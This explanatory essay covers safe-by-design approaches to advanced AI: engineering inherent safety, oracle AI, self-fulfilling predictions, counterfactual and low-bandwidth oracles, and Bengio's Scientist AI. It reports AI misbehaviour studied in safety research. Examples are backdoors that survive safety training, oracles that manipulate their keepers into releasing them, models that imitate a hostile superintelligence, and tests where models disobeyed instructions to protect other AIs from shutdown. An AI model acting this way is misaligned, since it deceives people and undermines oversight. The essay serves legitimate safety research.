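# Inherently safe system designs for advanced AI: what they aim for and why they are hard to achieve

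## What does it mean for an AI system to be safe by design?

Inherently safe system designs aim to make advanced AI safe through the structure of the system, or through limits that other components enforce on it. Most AI safety work instead tries to give a model good values through training. Proposals range from AI that only answers questions to AI that may act only after a separate program has checked a proof that the action is acceptable. Researchers disagree about how far anyone could verify such designs, and about whether the resulting systems would be useful enough for people to choose them.

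### Inherent safety in engineering

The idea comes from chemical engineering. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Chemical plants stored large quantities of flammable and toxic material and relied on safety equipment and procedures to contain it. Kletz asked whether they needed the material in the first place. According to Dennis Hendershot's introduction to the subject in CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, the lecture led to the rule that engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard and manage it only where elimination is not feasible.

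The case of methyl isocyanate shows how much the rule can matter. Pesticide makers use this highly toxic chemical as an intermediate, a substance made in one production step and consumed in the next. The US National Academies attribute thousands of deaths in Bhopal, India, in 1984 to it. According to an account of Kletz's views in Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, storing it was convenient but not necessary. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Instead, tens of tons leaked from a storage tank.

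DuPont developed a process of this kind in 1985. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the older Union Carbide method produced liquid methyl isocyanate of 99.9 percent purity, which the plant in Institute, West Virginia, then stored. DuPont's plant in LaPorte, Texas, made the chemical as a gas and fed it almost immediately into pesticide production, so the site never held much of it. However, according to an analysis by Bayer, a later owner of the West Virginia plant, DuPont's process left more impurities, which could make the finished pesticide clump in the case of aldicarb.

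When a hazard can't be removed, a designer can sometimes still arrange for physics to contain it, which engineers call passive safety. On 3 April 1986 a team in Idaho ran Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a small sodium-cooled research reactor, at full power with its automatic shutdown disabled. Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002) describes the two tests that followed. In one, the team cut the electricity to the pumps that drove coolant through the core. In the other, it stopped the secondary pump, so that heat could no longer leave the main cooling system. Both times the temperature rose briefly, but within ten minutes it had settled near its normal level and the reactor had shut down. This happened because metal fuel expands as it heats, which moves the fissile atoms apart, so neutrons strike fewer of them and the chain reaction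 slows. The steel and sodium around the core also expand, which lets more neutrons escape.

The engineers had worked out beforehand why this would happen, and the test confirmed their explanation. *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests* describes the temperature changes as mild, "as predicted", with no damage to the core. A commercial-scale Chinese plant has since passed comparable tests, according to ANS's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test*.

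*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses a lawn mower to illustrate four kinds of safety measure. Replacing the mower with a string trimmer is an inherent measure because it removes the spinning blade. The metal deck over the blade is a passive measure, since it protects feet just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go is active because it has to work at the right moment. Telling the user to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Reliability usually falls in that order, though most real systems need several of the four.

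Engineers say "safer" rather than "safe". The National Research Council explains that a claim of inherent safety makes sense only for a particular hazard, because a change that removes one danger may introduce another. Hendershot's example is a factory that replaces a flammable solvent with carbon dioxide and then has to work at high pressure. The sodium in the Idaho reactor has the safety advantage of boiling far above the core's working temperature, but it is dangerous in contact with air or water. Some hazards cannot be removed without making the product useless. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. This problem is acute for AI, because the ability to make plans and carry them out is much of what people want from it and much of what could make it dangerous.

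### Where a model's values come from

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. A language model is first trained to imitate text. Developers run it over a vast body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If the fragment that comes next received probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The trained model can continue a text much as its author might have, even if that author was careless or dishonest.

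Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one method, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the score. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes this method as a default ingredient of current practice. Another AI can also do the judging, guided by a set of written rules. In programming and mathematics, the score may come from the task itself, such as whether the code passes its tests.

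A model's trained values are the goals and dispositions it acquires through training rather than explicit programming, whether or not its developers intended them. The training reward depends on what the model does, not why, so a model that is honest everywhere can earn the same reward as one that is honest only in situations resembling its training. Dung and Mai count the resulting uncertainty about behavior in new situations among the failures that most current techniques share.

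Testing alone cannot easily rule out rare dangerous failures, even in the best case. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of seeing no such failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0003 and *n* = 10,000, that chance is about 5 percent. Ten thousand tests without a dangerous failure are therefore barely enough to exclude, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate that would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

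The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble conditions of use, but they may not. Dung and Mai describe a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues examined models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces bad behaviour only when it appears in the prompt. Training on human ratings, examples of good conduct and deliberately hostile prompts could fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a well-behaved model. Betley and colleagues found that values can also shift with further training. Training models on the narrow task of writing insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated areas.

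Testing is still useful because it finds failures that developers can fix. But *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, states that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, does provide them, but it works poorly for large systems and for properties that concern meaning and have no formula. Nobody can explain why a large language model would be safe as reactor engineers can explain why the core would cool.

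### Four ways to build safety in

An AI system is safe by design, or inherently safe, when the case for its safety rests on its structure or on enforced limits rather than on the values it learned in training. As in engineering, such a claim always concerns a specific harm, and a design that rules out one harm may not prevent another.

The definition refers to a system because a model is only one part of what people use. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it book flights or repair software, developers surround it with a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model, passes it data and carries out the actions it proposes. Together, the model and scaffold can form an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in 2026 that people should treat AI as a component and make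 the system around it safe, without waiting for the component itself to become safe. This approach is appealing partly because programmers can read a scaffold line by line, which no one can usefully do with a model's billions of weights.

One approach is to build an AI system without goals, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose with Scientist AI. If a company wanted to reduce the cost of running its servers, such a system might estimate a 70 percent chance that closing a certain data centre would save money, and people would decide what to do. The system itself would not have the goal of lowering the cost.

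Other designs keep the goal but limit how hard the agent optimises or how much it may change. Without such limits, an agent told to minimise a server bill might switch everything off to bring the bill to zero. A limited agent would settle for a plan that is good by ordinary standards, or would incur a penalty for large changes to its surroundings.

A more familiar method is to restrict what the system can access. The scaffold might let the agent read bills and resize test machines but not give it the password to the customer database. The agent could not then use that password to delete a customer's records, whatever its goals.

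Finally, a design can require each change the AI proposes to come with a mathematical proof that, for instance, no backups will be lost. A small independent program would check the proof before anything ran. This is the idea behind guaranteed safe AI.

These measures can be compared with those in Hendershot's mower example. Removing goals is the closest to an inherent measure. A missing password is more or less passive, and a checker that has to catch each bad action is active. Training a model to refuse harmful requests looks most like the steel-toed shoes, because the hazard remains and safety depends on how the operator behaves. The categories can overlap. In some designs the checker is also a trained model, so part of the safety claim still depends on training.

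Proposals this different need a common set of questions:

- What property do the designers promise?
- Which component enforces it?
- What assumptions does the promise need?
- How much usefulness does it cost?

The table puts them to the two engineering cases and to an ordinary trained model.

| | Methyl isocyanate without storage | Experimental Breeder Reactor-II | Model trained to refuse harmful requests |
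|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No large leak of the chemical | No core damage when cooling fails | No help with harmful requests |
| Enforcing component | The absence of a tank | Expansion of the fuel and the material around it | None that anyone can single out; the behaviour depends on the weights as a whole |
| Assumptions | The next production step can take the gas as it arrives | The materials expand as calculated; the sodium stays sealed in | Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations |
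| Cost | More impurities in the chemical | A coolant that needs careful handling | Small, since similar training also makes the model more helpful |

The trained model does best on cost and worst on the two rows above it. Designs for inherently safe AI tend to show the reverse. Dung and Mai observe that most of them either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that depart significantly from the standard way of training the strongest models. Restricting reach is an exception, because a scaffold can withhold a password from any model, however developers trained it. For the other designs, a developer would have to give up methods known to produce capable systems. Dung and Mai call this sacrifice a safety tax, and the larger it is, the more tempted developers are to avoid it.

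Dung and Mai argue for accepting this trade-off because safeguards can fail together. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same condition defeats all ten, the combined risk is still one in ten. Common training methods rely on the same assumptions, so they are likely to fail together, while a design that doesn't rely on those assumptions could still work when they are false. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only one safe-by-design proposal, Scientist AI. They also warn that a mathematical guarantee can rest on too narrow a definition of safety or apply to a system so weak that nobody uses it.

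### Who works on it

The field is small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 10 to 100 people work full-time on guaranteed safe AI and 1 to 10 on Scientist AI. It estimates that more than 500 work on adjusting existing models through their outputs, the standard approach at the large companies. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so these numbers are rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Groups in the two smaller areas include LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, and ARIA, a British government research agency. The National Science Foundation has funded related academic work on autonomous systems that learn.

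The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a newer nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. For RESI, "safe by design" means that researchers specify a safety property in advance and achieve it through mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment. Among other things, RESI plans to study whether guarantees still hold when several parts are combined into a larger system, and which guarantees are impossible.

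The model for this is modern cryptography. For centuries people invented ciphers, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali instead began by defining what it would mean for a cipher to be secure. In one standard version, an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them and has to guess which. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss:

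Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ + ε, where ε is negligibly small.

Cryptographers could then build ciphers to meet this definition and prove that anyone who broke one could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. RESI notes that such mechanisms have withstood decades of attack and enormous growth in computing power.

The analogy with cryptography is encouraging about the method, but less so about how soon it could produce results. Cryptographers could define security in terms of messages, keys and an attacker's guesses, but their original definitions left out the time and electrical power a computation takes. Attackers have measured one or the other to recover keys from devices that ran sound ciphers. With AI, the definition is the harder part. Participants at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* offered notions of safety that included "the quadrotor does not hit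 the ceiling", which is easy to formalise, and "bad things do not happen", which is not. They agreed that what counts as safe depends on context, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

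## Is a system that only answers questions safe?

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It might estimate next year's wheat harvest or explain why a bridge design would fail, and people would then decide what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea at length, and Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

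In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (what a system is able to do). An oracle, a system that only answers questions, keeps the intelligence but has almost no affordances. It can't move money or run a laboratory. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, and that researchers might use it to help design safer agents. Developers would also confine it physically and digitally, so that only answers left the system.

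Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still found considerable challenges in this narrow approach. Even a perfectly confined system has to release its answers to be useful. An answer can manipulate the person who reads it, bring about the event it predicts, or, even if honest, describe a plan that is dangerous to carry out.

### Manipulative answers and dangerous plans

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement and consider an oracle that chooses answers to maximise a reward. In their model, at least one possible answer would persuade the oracle's keepers to release it, and release brings the highest reward. The oracle therefore gives that answer, whatever the question.

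The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Nobody knows whether such an answer exists, but a design that is safe even if it does will also be safe in easier cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which people playing the oracle persuaded people playing the supervisor to release them surprisingly often. They also see a weak form of the problem in news feeds that deliver stories to reinforce what readers already think.

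An answer can be dangerous without being manipulative. Bengio's blog post *AI Scientists* observes that a system able to answer "how do I achieve this goal?" can plan. If each question includes fresh sensor readings and someone carries out each answer, the system and its user together behave like an agent. A short scaffolding program could replace the user. The goal might also be malicious, and the system's honesty does not protect against that. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an honest predictor but places deliberate misuse outside the scope of its safety argument.

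Accurate answers can also mislead a well-meaning user. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that accurately predicts what a set of cameras will show. A user asks it to assess many plans and picks the one that leads to the largest number of happy people on camera. The winning plan could be one in which people only look happy on camera. Every prediction was correct, but none covered whether the people were actually happy, which is what the user cared about. The user might notice the flaw by studying the plan, but people would consult a very capable oracle precisely about plans they couldn't work out themselves.

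### Predictions that make themselves true

Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* records an argument that finding correct beliefs among many incorrect ones is already a form of optimisation, with correctness as its goal. This seems harmless for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather, but people react to forecasts about themselves, and their reactions can affect whether those forecasts come true.

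In performative prediction, publishing a prediction changes the thing predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something as well as describing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. The effect can be welcome, since a forecast of illness is most useful if it helps a doctor prevent the illness.

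Long before AI, social scientists worried that a forecast could change the event it predicted. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts a debate going back to the 1920s over whether this made it impossible to forecast social events. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. If the outcome varies smoothly with the published probability, at least one value will still be right after people have read it. The remaining difficulty is that more than one value may be right.

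Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which frightened depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability *p*, the actual probability becomes:

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is consistent if f(*p*) = *p*, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The 60 percent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 50 percent instead, the actual chance is 47.6 percent, and if it keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast falls to 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, the forecast rises to 90. So there are two stable forecasts, a calm one at 10 percent and an alarming one at 90 percent.

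Suppose the system receives the same logarithmic penalty used to train language models. The table shows the average penalty for several forecasts, using natural logarithms.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are equally accurate and receive the same penalty, even though the first means a quiet week for the depositors and the second means probable disaster. A system that searched for the lowest penalty would instead publish about 97 percent. That forecast slightly overstates the chance of a run, but it makes a run almost certain, and almost certain events are easy to predict.

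Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. The logarithmic penalty is one of the strictly proper scoring rules, which give honest probabilities the best score as long as forecasts don't affect events. For every such rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is inconsistent, even when only one consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost always inconsistent. A designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired for yes-or-no questions, but no rule achieves this for questions with more than two outcomes.

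Hubinger and colleagues worry about what a forecasting system would do if it had more influence than a newspaper. It would favour stable and predictable futures, and they note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". Readers might refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but then the system would score best by forecasting futures that only looked good. Some bad forecasts would also come true despite readers' objections. For example, a shareholder who hears that a price will fall is better off selling, even though the price falls because everyone sells.

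Whether real models would behave this way is uncertain. A language model learns from text that already exists, so its predictions during training can't change that text. Hubinger and colleagues note that this gives the model no incentive either to exploit the influence of its predictions or to ignore it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or the market might also repeatedly select the models that had forecast best in deployment. The theory shows that the incentive can exist, but there seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether language models exploit the effects of their own predictions.

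### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for influencing readers. For a question about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, it works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer *o*, which nobody has seen yet.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone ever will. With a small probability, say one in a hundred, an erasure occurs.
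3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the result with the answer and gives a reward for accuracy.

With the reward −(*F* − *o*)² in erasure cases, the expected reward over all cases is

−P(erasure) × [Var(*F* | erasure) + (E[*F* | erasure] − *o*)²].

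The variance term measures how unpredictable the profit is when nobody has read the forecast, so the oracle's answer can't affect it. The oracle can only increase its reward by shrinking the other term, which means setting *o* equal to the profit expected if nobody reads the forecast. A manipulative message would gain it nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the message.

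The design also settles which answer to give about the bank. Suppose the chance of a run would be 30 percent if the newspaper published nothing. A counterfactual oracle then has one best answer, 30 percent, and no reason to push events towards calm or panic. But printing that answer lowers the chance to 24.6 percent, so the forecast is accurate only if it is not published.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this drawback by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, each company earned a fixed amount. When people saw the forecast, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The only public forecast that would have come true for that company was 10.5, and the design did not train the network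 to find it. During training, the network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for public ones.

People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that someone who asks about future risks wants forecasts that defeat themselves. "The dam will fail if nobody reads this" is a useful warning because the reader can then repair the dam. Heitzig's objection applies better to other questions. If a founder asks whether her company will succeed, she and her investors will read the answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false.

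The scoring also works only if a machine can eventually check the answer. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment in erasure cases without having seen the forecast, or the oracle has nothing to learn from. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, ten thousand questions produce only a hundred scores. People also have to accept losing the answer when an erasure occurs. If they put the question to a second oracle instead, the first may predict the world in which they read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer can again influence the outcome being predicted.

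The mathematics also assumes a system whose only goal is this reward, but a trained model may have acquired other goals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, one contributor doubts that training only on cases where predictions have no effect can instil the right incentives for cases where they do. This doubt applies here because predictions have no effect in the erased cases. Hubinger and colleagues add that hiding one system's answer may not be enough if there are many predictors, because another AI could anticipate the hidden answer and publish a forecast based on it.

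Other designs let people read every answer and try to control which of the consistent forecasts they get. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value that repeated correction would reach from there, which for the bank is 10 to 30 percent. Heitzig argues that reporting any single number would involve choosing between futures, and that a rule fixed in advance takes this choice away from the system. However, the rule needs estimates of how people would react to many possible answers, and only the estimate for the answer they actually read can be tested against events.

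Bengio and colleagues would instead have the scaffold choose, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The predictor should have no incentive to favor a particular result, because consequence-invariant training never rewards it for what its outputs cause. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete, with each forecasting what will happen if readers react in a particular way. If one predictor's gain is the other's loss, neither benefits from a more predictable world, because it improves both predictors' forecasts equally.

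### Shortening the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but allows each one to carry very little information. The designers list the permitted answers and satisfy themselves that none could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

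For example, the list might contain 11 companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, and people may act on the answer. At the end of the week, a program ranks the companies by share performance. The reward is (11 − *r*)/10, where *r* is the chosen company's rank, so the oracle gets 1 for the best company, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

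Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this design doesn't depend entirely on what the system cares about. An oracle that wanted to escape still could not write a persuasive letter, because its answer can only be a company's name. This limit resembles passive safety measures in engineering, such as the deck over a mower's blade. But it applies only to each answer separately, so an oracle that cared about its rewards over many questions might spread a dangerous message across several harmless-looking answers. The safety argument therefore still requires each question to be a separate episode, in which the system doesn't care about later ones.

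Limiting an oracle to short answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If it is asked whether a bank will suffer a run and publicly answers "yes", that answer could start the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same when an answer is announced. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

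Limiting the length of an oracle's answers also limits the questions people can ask. Five yes-or-no digits, or bits, can distinguish only 32 answers, while a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. If designers trust messages of up to five bits, they could ask two oracles for half the answer each, but the halves might combine into a dangerous message. Splitting the answer is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they request the second. Most useful documents can't be divided into parts that people can check separately.

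The design could also handle some harder questions, such as which of several research projects to fund. Nobody would know how the unfunded projects would have turned out, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice together with a random project from the list, and rewarding the oracle based on how much better its choice does. The judgement of which did better can be entirely subjective, so the designers don't need a formula for success. The design seems practical for comparisons like this one, but the oracle can't write the research itself.

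### Predicting a dangerous author

People often want long answers, which language models produce by continuing a text. Hubinger and colleagues treat such a model as a predictor of which documents would appear in its training data. On this view, the prompt is evidence about what kind of world would contain the text so far, and the model predicts how the text continues in that world.

The quality of the answer then depends on what kind of document the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). The model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, as most articles with that heading would. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution.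 A user can therefore get a better answer by presenting the prompt as part of a document by a better author.

At some point the most likely author of a text is no longer human. Hubinger and colleagues compare a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, when the players would have been people, with the same request in 2022, when they would almost certainly have been computers. Another GPT-3.5 model, asked to continue an article on the future of AI, ended it with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. A predictor will predict an AI author more often as AI-written text becomes more common and improves.

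An AI author may be a hostile one. Suppose a predictor gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the alignment problem within a year. It gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the existence of a hostile superintelligence that would publish a false solution in order to deceive whoever read it. Neither is likely. But a prompt that presents a solution from next year rules out every world in which no such text appears. Among the worlds that remain, the hostile author is ten times as likely as the human one:

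0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91 percent

The predictor would then imitate the hostile AI's writing as accurately as it could, even if it were neither hostile nor superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to imitate a malign superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should follow. Erasing some answers would not help, because the imitated AI, rather than the predictor, is the one trying to influence people.

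Developers could try to keep a predictive model from imitating a hostile AI. They could write a prompt describing a world in which AI progress has stalled, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the model may infer that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learned to predict only human authors, but they would have to catch nearly all of it, and a superintelligence could still manipulate people into writing what it wanted.

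The remedy that holds up best is to ask for less ambitious texts. If the prompt describes a useful paper that people have an even chance of writing, the probability that the text comes from the hostile author in the example is only about 0.2 percent. That risk still adds up over many texts, and if it is independent from one to the next, a user can expect about one hostile text in every 500. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts could produce work somewhat beyond what an average person can do, perhaps as good as that of the best conceivable group of people. Asking for anything better than that comes close to asking for a text written by an AI.

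A predictor that gives probabilities for statements, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would avoid part of this problem. Someone could ask it how likely a proposed solution is to work, rather than what the solution's author would write next. The answer is useful only if the predictor has no goals of its own that would lead it to distort the probability.

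## Can a predictor be trained to have no goals of its own?

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that has no preference about what happens after it answers. Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That version combined a component that produces theories to explain data with one that uses the theories to answer questions, and the case for its safety was mostly informal. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which states the conditions training would have to meet and derives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

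The design is based on a diagnosis of how ordinary models acquire unwanted goals. Bengio blames both stages of training in the September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so a model that imitates the text also reproduces goal-directed patterns. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because staying in operation helps a model with almost any task that earns a reward. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio pointed to tests in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how that would earn a model any reward, but people do protect others like themselves. This suggests that the models learned the behaviour by imitating people, but doesn't prove it.

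### One medical claim, from web page to answer

Suppose a seller's website claims that a herbal extract lowers blood pressure. A small published trial supports the claim, but a cardiologist writes on a forum that the extract does nothing. An ordinary language model's answer about the extract would depend on which of these authors the prompt led it to imitate.

Before Scientist AI trained on the claim, a step called contextualisation would turn it into a record of who said what, such as "The seller's website stated in 2025 that the extract lowers blood pressure". This record, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, is true even if the extract is useless. They reserve a second, visibly different form, called factual syntax, for statements about the world. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run can enter the training data in this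 form. The trial's individual blood pressure readings might qualify, but its conclusion would not.

Next, a neural network learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior of a statement, which is the probability reached by starting from an initial estimate, called the prior, and updating it correctly on every record. For a statement *y* in context *x*, with *n* records, the posterior is P_n(*y* | *x*) and the network's estimate is Q(*y* | *x*). The training penalty reaches zero only when Q equals P_n on every question.

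To see what the target looks like, suppose the prior probability that the extract works is 30 percent. The seller would probably advertise it either way, with a chance of 90 percent if it works and 80 percent if it doesn't. The chance of a favourable trial is 60 percent if it works and 10 percent if it doesn't, and the chance that the cardiologist dismisses it is 30 or 60 percent. If nothing else connects the three records, the odds that the extract works are

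(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 1.45,

which is a probability of 59 percent. The advertisement hardly matters, because the seller would probably have written it anyway. A thousand copies would add little more if a single advertising campaign explains them all.

The real calculation covers too many statements at once for any computer to do exactly, so the predictor approximates it with the help of a component called the explainer. For each question, the explainer proposes a few hidden causes in ordinary language, such as "the seller paid for other trials, which failed, and never published them". The predictor then estimates how likely each cause is and averages over the possibilities. For example, it might estimate a 40 percent chance that the unpublished failures exist. If the extract has a 25 percent chance of working when they exist and a 65 percent chance when they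 don't, the predictor's answer is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 65 = 49 percent.

Whenever a record states that someone made a claim, the explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible hidden causes. The predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the claimed fact, even on the many subjects where the data contain little except claims.

The last stage is the scaffold, which receives a patient's question and obtains the figure of 49 percent. Before releasing this answer, the scaffold uses the same predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. It measures the increase as the change in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the harm is a stroke and the designers have set the threshold for withholding an answer at 0.2. If the answer would raise the patient's risk from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, the increase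 is about 0.1 and the scaffold releases the answer. If the patient has written that any figure above 40 percent is reason enough to stop taking prescribed tablets, the answer might double the risk to 0.20 percent. The increase is then about 0.7, and the scaffold withholds the answer.

People choose the harm and the threshold, and can describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this separates Scientist AI from designs that need a mathematical formula for harm. He considers such a formula essentially impossible to write where people and society are involved. If a description has several meanings, the predictor should take the dangerous ones into account, which makes the guardrail more likely to refuse.

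### Training that ignores consequences

Rewriting the data is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people's goals, and a second condition, consequence-invariant training, is meant to stop it from acquiring goals through rewards. Under this condition, developers never reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause in the world.

This rule forbids much of what AI companies now do. Training on human ratings breaks it because it rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. So does reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for completing tasks in the world. Developers also save many versions of a model during training, and they must choose among them using the fixed training data, not how well each performed after release, even if performance is measured by forecast accuracy.

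The rule about forecasts is there because rewarding a system for predictions that later come true would bring back the oracle's incentive to make the world easier to predict. Bengio adds that such a system could gain by lying to obtain more computing power. Training a system to fit existing records creates neither incentive.

The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on such forecasts. Developers may also record what happened after an answer and add it to later training data as an ordinary observation.

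Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version of the rule with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and any value it publishes between 25 and 75 percent becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone does not prevent the predictor from steering the marker. It could bring the marker to +5 by publishing 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right.

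The formal rule uses relabellings of the future that change neither the past nor the prior, such as exchanging left and right. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the original and relabelled worlds alike, so if it publishes 75 percent at −3, it must publish 25 percent at +3. Steering to +5 would require 75 percent in both places, so the rule forbids it. But the rule allows steering to zero, because exchanging left and right leaves zero unchanged. How much the rule protects in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which the paper does not analyse.

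The paper also applies the rule to the training process rather than to every predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost always have some lopsided errors. An auditor could check that the training code contains no forbidden reward, but testing the predictor's answers would not easily reveal a violation. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to break the rule outside the code. If the company sells two versions and continues with the one customers prefer, it has selected a predictor by its effects on people.

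### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Even training that ignores consequences could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues analyse this risk by choosing a specific harmful event, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their argument concerns harms that take many coordinated errors, in which the predictor underestimates the danger of one step after another and the guardrail allows every step.

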